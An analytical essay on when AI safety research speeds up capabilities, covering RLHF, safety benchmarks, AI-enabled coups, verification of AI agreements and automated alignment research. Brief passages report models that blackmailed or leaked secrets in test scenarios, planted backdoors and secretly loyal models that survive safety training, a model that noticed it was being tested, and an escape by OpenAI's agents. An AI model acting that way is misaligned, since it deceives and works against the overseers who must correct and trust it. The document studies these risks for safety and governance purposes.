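Understanding why a model works can help an engineer build a stronger one. The 2023 LessWrong post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* therefore asked researchers to stop publishing interpretability work once it could significantly advance the frontier, and to share it only with people who had promised not to use it that way. The post's writer guessed that the field was not yet close to that point. According to *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, the AI researcher Connor Leahy begged people to stop publishing such work altogether.

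There was some evidence for the worry that safety research can advance AI capabilities. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, quote the designers of a model that could handle longer texts as writing that their work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines a similar case, an architecture named Hungry Hungry Hippos, and takes it as a reason not to publish most good interpretability research. But it concludes that the papers in question would probably not bring advanced AI much closer.

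Secrecy would also slow safety research. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that tools such as cars improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Alignment researchers developed it for language models as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how it was then used. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 and reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. It then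 used RLHF in ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. DeepMind used RLHF in its Sparrow model, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo doubts this because of the comparison between the two models. He relies partly on his own memories, and nobody can test how the decade would have gone without RLHF. He complains that researchers who wanted to work on important systems could always find an argument that speeding up one part of AI would do no harm, but he doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

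### What safety benchmarks can show

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. The researchers combined twelve capability tests into a single score for each of several dozen language models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how much people or AI judges like a model's answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its better scores on such safety tests as progress on safety.

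But this correlation shows that capability raises some safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. Research that only raises those scores may be unnecessary, but the correlation gives no reason to think it dangerous.

Later studies found no general rule for how safety scores relate to capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In one test, models read records of AI agents at work and identified the unsafe ones. The correlation between scores on this test and a general-knowledge test was 0.71 under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. Models with higher general-knowledge scores were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios.

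Model size also has mixed effects on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models resisted attacks better in Google's Gemma family but worse in the Llama and Qwen families. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the larger of two open models from OpenAI misbehaved in 12.5% of the cases that the smaller one handled safely. With Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of the cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2% of cases. *aiXamine* (2026) attributes such differences mainly to how developers train a model after its basic training, although very small models may be unable to learn complex safe behaviour.

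If models of similar size can differ this much in safety, researchers can improve safety without building larger models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much effort this takes as models grow. For one family of text classifiers, the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew as:

N^0.60, where N is the size of the model

A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computing for protection, so protection took a falling share of a budget that grows with model size. Canale got less certain results for other faults, such as flattering the user, and makes no claim about current frontier models. The classifiers are at least an example of protection that researchers can measure and fund separately from capability.

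### How much acceleration is worth accepting

A project can speed up capability and still lower the risk. Suppose that everyone else's safety research reduces the risk from a future system by a fraction r each year, and that one project makes the system arrive x years sooner. The project is worthwhile only if it reduces the remaining risk by more than:

1 − (1 − r)^x

| System arrives sooner by | If others cut the risk by 10% a year | If others cut the risk by 50% a year |
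|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Six months | 5.1% | 29% |

A typical interpretability paper probably brings advanced AI closer by less than a day, so even a small benefit would justify it. RLHF may have brought it closer by months, and its supporters would need to show a much larger benefit. The table leaves out the time that institutions lose. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that faster AI progress leaves less time for work that depends on the calendar, such as raising money for new projects or developing ways to check how countries use their chips.

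### When a safer system reaches the market too soon

Safety research can remove two obstacles for AI developers. The first is that a product that visibly fails is hard to sell. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. The second, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that developers can't make good use of unsafe systems for automated research, so alignment difficulties may slow capability progress.

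Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from launching it but too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a launch is worth 10 to the developer, which would lose 50 in a catastrophe, so it launches if the risk is below 20%. Society gains 20 from the launch but would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, so it benefits only if the risk is below 2%.

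| Risk before and after the research | Does the developer launch? | Average value to society before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 10% | Only after the research | 0, then −80 |
| 15%, then 5% | Either way | −130, then −30 |
| 30%, then 1% | Only after the research | 0, then +10 |

Safety research does harm only if it leads a developer to release a system that the developer would otherwise have held back. Companies in 2026 sell agents whose misbehaviour they can't fully prevent, a situation that resembles the middle row. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, more alignment work helps with the systems now on sale, while the top row may apply to a future system that is too obviously dangerous to release.

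A regulator that could refuse licences would remove the problem without anyone holding back the research. Guest and colleagues recommend this, along with outside audits, because developers may also overestimate how safe a system is. They suggest that the world may have benefited when Microsoft released its erratic Bing chatbot in 2023 without the RLHF that could have hidden its faults. People learned about misalignment from a product that did little damage. But leaving faults in more powerful systems as a warning would be reckless.

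### Reliable AI in the wrong hands

An aligned AI system obeys even a developer who intends harm, which Guest and colleagues called the "bad principal problem". A dictator might hesitate to put unreliable AI in charge of surveillance or weapons because it could fail or turn against him. Better alignment would remove that risk.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems could replace them. Someone could also make a widely used system secretly loyal to a person or group, so that it works normally until they need it. And a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and persuade people.

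Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit for secret loyalties and give more than one group access. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures could begin before anyone solves alignment.

Relying on unreliable AI to protect against coups would be a mistake. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* noted that someone who attempted one would have to trust AI systems with power while few humans were able to check them. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 2% chance of a coup. Alignment research that halved the first and doubled the second would lower the total from 12% to 9%. If the chance of a coup started at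 6%, the same research would raise the total from 16% to 17%. So the case for holding back alignment research depends on how likely a coup already is, and rules that reduce that chance also make the research safer.

The audits need alignment research. A secret loyalty is a kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. Canale planted backdoors in open models, then tried to remove them through training. He needed only 128 to 256 examples when he knew the signal, but when he didn't, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes he tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's audits could catch a model trained to sabotage it openly, but a secretly loyal model would try to look normal.

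The concern about power is therefore a good reason to decide who may give an AI system orders, and which orders it must refuse, before giving it control of an army or a ministry. It also gives researchers a reason not to develop methods for making a model secretly and unconditionally obey one person, but it is a poor reason to stop research on detecting such loyalties.

### Problems that remain after alignment

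In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens lists eight problems that could ruin the future even if alignment succeeds: misuse, the treatment of animals, the welfare of AI systems, extreme suffering caused by conflicts between AIs, the gradual loss of human influence, permanent mass unemployment, malevolent people and moral error. He expects little progress on them within ten years, partly because some similar philosophical problems have seen hardly any progress in 300 years. A mistake about even one of the eight might be disastrous.

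If researchers had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, they would have a 0.4% chance of solving all eight. Even with a 90% chance for each, they would have only a 43% chance of solving them all. The true chance could be higher because progress on one problem may help with another, and not every failure would be a catastrophe.

Dickens considers four other ways people could use their effort: studying which approach to take, pausing frontier AI, building human-level AI to help with the problems, or finding ways to make a superintelligence more likely to solve them. He prefers the pause but has doubts about it. AI companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment but almost none to work on AI welfare or moral philosophy, so they probably won't solve those problems on their own. However, most people don't care much about those problems either, so a pause might not lead to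 solutions. An aligned superintelligence might solve them better than humans would.

One commenter also objected that several of the problems are mainly questions of governance, which would require political decisions more than discoveries. Another noted that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists, but none has. If nobody has made a large effort, 300 years of slow progress is weaker evidence of what such an effort could achieve.

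At most, this argument is a reason to spend less on research now and more on gaining time, because unlike the other arguments it doesn't include the claim that the research does harm. But Dickens wants the pause to last until people know how to solve the problems, and they can hardly learn that without research.

### Research that makes rules possible

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the best reply in his 2020 essay *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*. AI companies can answer a demand from the public or a government by saying that it is technically impossible to meet. If researchers show that it is possible, the demand becomes harder to dismiss and a law can require it. Critch therefore wanted researchers to anticipate such demands and have methods ready to meet them. For example, a legislature that wants to know whether a developer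 trained a model on stolen medical records would have to take the developer's word for it unless there was a way to check.

In the test-ban formula q = w × m, Critch's argument is mainly about m, the chance that governments can check an agreement. But proof that a rule can work may also raise w, governments' willingness to agree, since politicians have less reason to propose rules that nobody can apply.

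*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists the missing methods for data, computing power, models and the use of AI systems. People may need to assess each of these, examine it without exposing secrets, verify a claim about it or protect it from theft. For example, auditors may need to test a model thoroughly while its developer prevents them from copying it.

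Some safety research also depends on institutions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities are much less useful if nobody can hold development back after a bad result. If companies race and produce new models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each one before the next replaces it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a future in which AI systems do most of the alignment work, because they too will need enough time between generations. A rule that slows development can therefore make a month of safety research more valuable, and that research can supply the tests the rule requires.

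### Checking an agreement on AI

Verification is the clearest example of research that institutions need. Seismologists had to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes, while AI inspectors would have to find large collections of chips and work out what they are being used for.

Big data centres are fairly easy to find. In November 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published a database of the largest ones, based on satellite images and building permits. Visible cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power a site's chips use. These methods work less well for chips spread across ordinary buildings or hidden underground, so inspectors would also want sales records from the few companies that make the most advanced chips.

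Response times can also help show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a query that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software of this kind.

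It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company that serves customers sends and receives mostly short texts, while chips that train a large model together must repeatedly exchange huge amounts of data. An inspector could limit the connections between groups of chips. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, an update of two bytes for each parameter, and a connection that carries 0.125 gigabytes a second:

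70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

140 ÷ 0.125 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes for each exchange

A training run with 50,000 exchanges would spend 1.8 years on the exchanges alone, though the same connection could carry thousands of written replies a second. But in 2023, DeepMind researchers trained a small language model with about 500 times less communication than usual. If that worked equally well for the large model, the exchanges would take about 31 hours. This is why MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on training with scattered computers.

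Inspectors could also check an operator's account of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The operator would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a fraction f of the segments were false and inspectors repeated n of them, they would catch at least one with probability:

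1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments were false, 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks only cover segments that the operator declares, so inspectors would also need to know that no other chips were used.

A similar method works for a model in use. The same model can give slightly different answers on different chips because of rounding, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) allowed for these differences in *DiFR*. From 300 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), they could tell almost perfectly whether a server was running the promised model or a cheaper, compressed version. An inspector could rerun a sample of a data centre's answers in this way to confirm that its chips were serving customers as claimed. But the inspector would need a copy of the model, which no company would willingly give a foreign government, so the two sides would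 need a computer that both trust and neither can secretly copy from.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, permits, power use | Outsiders already do this for many sites |
| Where a chip is | Timed replies | Nvidia has demonstrated software |
| Whether a server runs the declared model | Repeat a sample of its answers | Works in experiments |
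| Whether a declared training run is genuine | Repeat segments of it | Small experiments; no test on a frontier run |
| Whether chips are secretly training together | Limit or monitor their connections | Designs, with evasion still an open problem |
| Whether researchers have found better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | No reliable technical method |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) brought such methods together in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But they warned that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not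 faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

In 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed computing logs that would give inspectors something specific to verify, but the logs would be only as reliable as the checks on them. The next step could be a joint trial, like the one American and Soviet scientists carried out at each other's nuclear test sites. Each country could run an agreed workload on older chips while the other's engineers tried to identify it and the hosts tried to fool them. Neither country would have to reveal a frontier model.

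### Safety research done by AI

If AI systems could do most safety research themselves, a short delay might be enough. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported encouraging results from Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

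The agents had an important advantage because people had already described each fault and found a way to measure it. An agent could try a method, read the score and try again. Researchers have no such score for faults that nobody has noticed, or for a powerful model that hides its intentions.

Someone must also decide which research ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill by asking models to choose between two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, so humans beat it by almost three times as much as the model did.

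Even 60% is only weak evidence of judgement. That is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If five models had guessed independently, at least one would have reached 55 about 18% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. There is no sign that judgement has improved along with the models' other abilities, though with so few pairs, the results don't show that it has become worse.

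Some researchers want to improve this judgement by training models to reason better about philosophy and other questions whose answers can't be checked. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that capability research needs the same skill. For example, asking a model to think step by step once looked like a minor trick, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. The post also argues that trust is a greater obstacle than skill, since nobody should hand alignment research to a system that might sabotage it.

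A commenter who works on such training replied that narrow skills can improve separately. For example, a model could learn Ainu, which has very few living speakers, without getting much better at anything else. He added that AI companies already put so much effort into automating AI research that outsiders could hardly speed it up. His argument about narrow skills is convincing for moral philosophy, but less so for judging research proposals, because a model that can pick a promising alignment experiment can probably pick a promising capability experiment too. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* likewise lists automated alignment researchers among the projects that closely resemble capability research.

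Companies could limit the overlap by controlling what the agents do first. For example, Anthropic could spend its 14-day wait running the new model on safety problems under close supervision, which would give the protective work a small head start. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would allow a more useful head start.

### Sorting research by danger and need

AI safety research is too varied for one rule. The decision to hold back a particular kind should depend on how much it adds to the danger and whether the protective institution needs it.

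| Kind of research | Does it add to the danger? | Does the institution need it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Very little | Yes, for any agreement between rivals | Speed it up now |
| Danger testing | Some, if a test goes wrong | Yes, for licences and safety cases | Continue, with secure containment first |
| Interpretability | Usually little | Yes, to check what tests miss | Continue, and withhold the rare dangerous result |
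| Alignment against deception and hidden loyalties | Usually little | Yes | Fund it publicly |
| Alignment that mainly makes products more useful | Yes | Hardly | Treat it as capability research |
| AI agents that do alignment research | Yes, because their skills transfer | Perhaps, if time is short | Allow it under supervision |

Verification belongs at the top because it slows nobody down and takes years to develop. A government could still abuse it by using monitoring devices to spy on rivals or its own citizens, and Baker and colleagues want safeguards against this. Researchers who study evasion may also teach people how to cheat, as Latter's theory of muffled nuclear tests could have done. Inspectors still need to know about such methods, so researchers should share them with the people who design the checks before publishing them.

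Danger testing supplies the evidence for almost every other rule. It can also make politicians pay attention. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the company's experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a legitimate aim if the experiment is sound, but testers who want a striking result may choose scenarios that exaggerate the danger. The tests can also cause harm, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed. It is therefore reasonable to argue for sequencing here, with laboratories securing the test environment before they put a capable agent in it.

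Regulators should also avoid relying on a single score. Wang and colleagues found that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on one test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. A licensing office that relied on this measure alone would therefore reward a useless program.

Interpretability can reveal whether a model behaves well only in tests, which an ordinary audit would miss. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Anthropic studied whether its Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected that it was being tested. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that people can't stop AI progress but can change "the order in which things are built". Interpretability is a good candidate to build early, because auditors could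 use it even without a treaty. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends weighing how much a result helps alignment against how much it helps capability. By that standard, most papers could be published, but a finding that made training ten times cheaper should go only to people working on safeguards.

Alignment research is the hardest to classify because the method that makes a model write better advertisements can also make it refuse to build a weapon. Guest and colleagues suggest that public funders support work that companies are likely to neglect, such as preventing models from seeking power or detecting unusual behaviour. They also suggest that critics examine each project's claim that it reduces risk. Companies will pay to make assistants more helpful anyway, so Larsen and Dean are right to count that work towards their computing cap.
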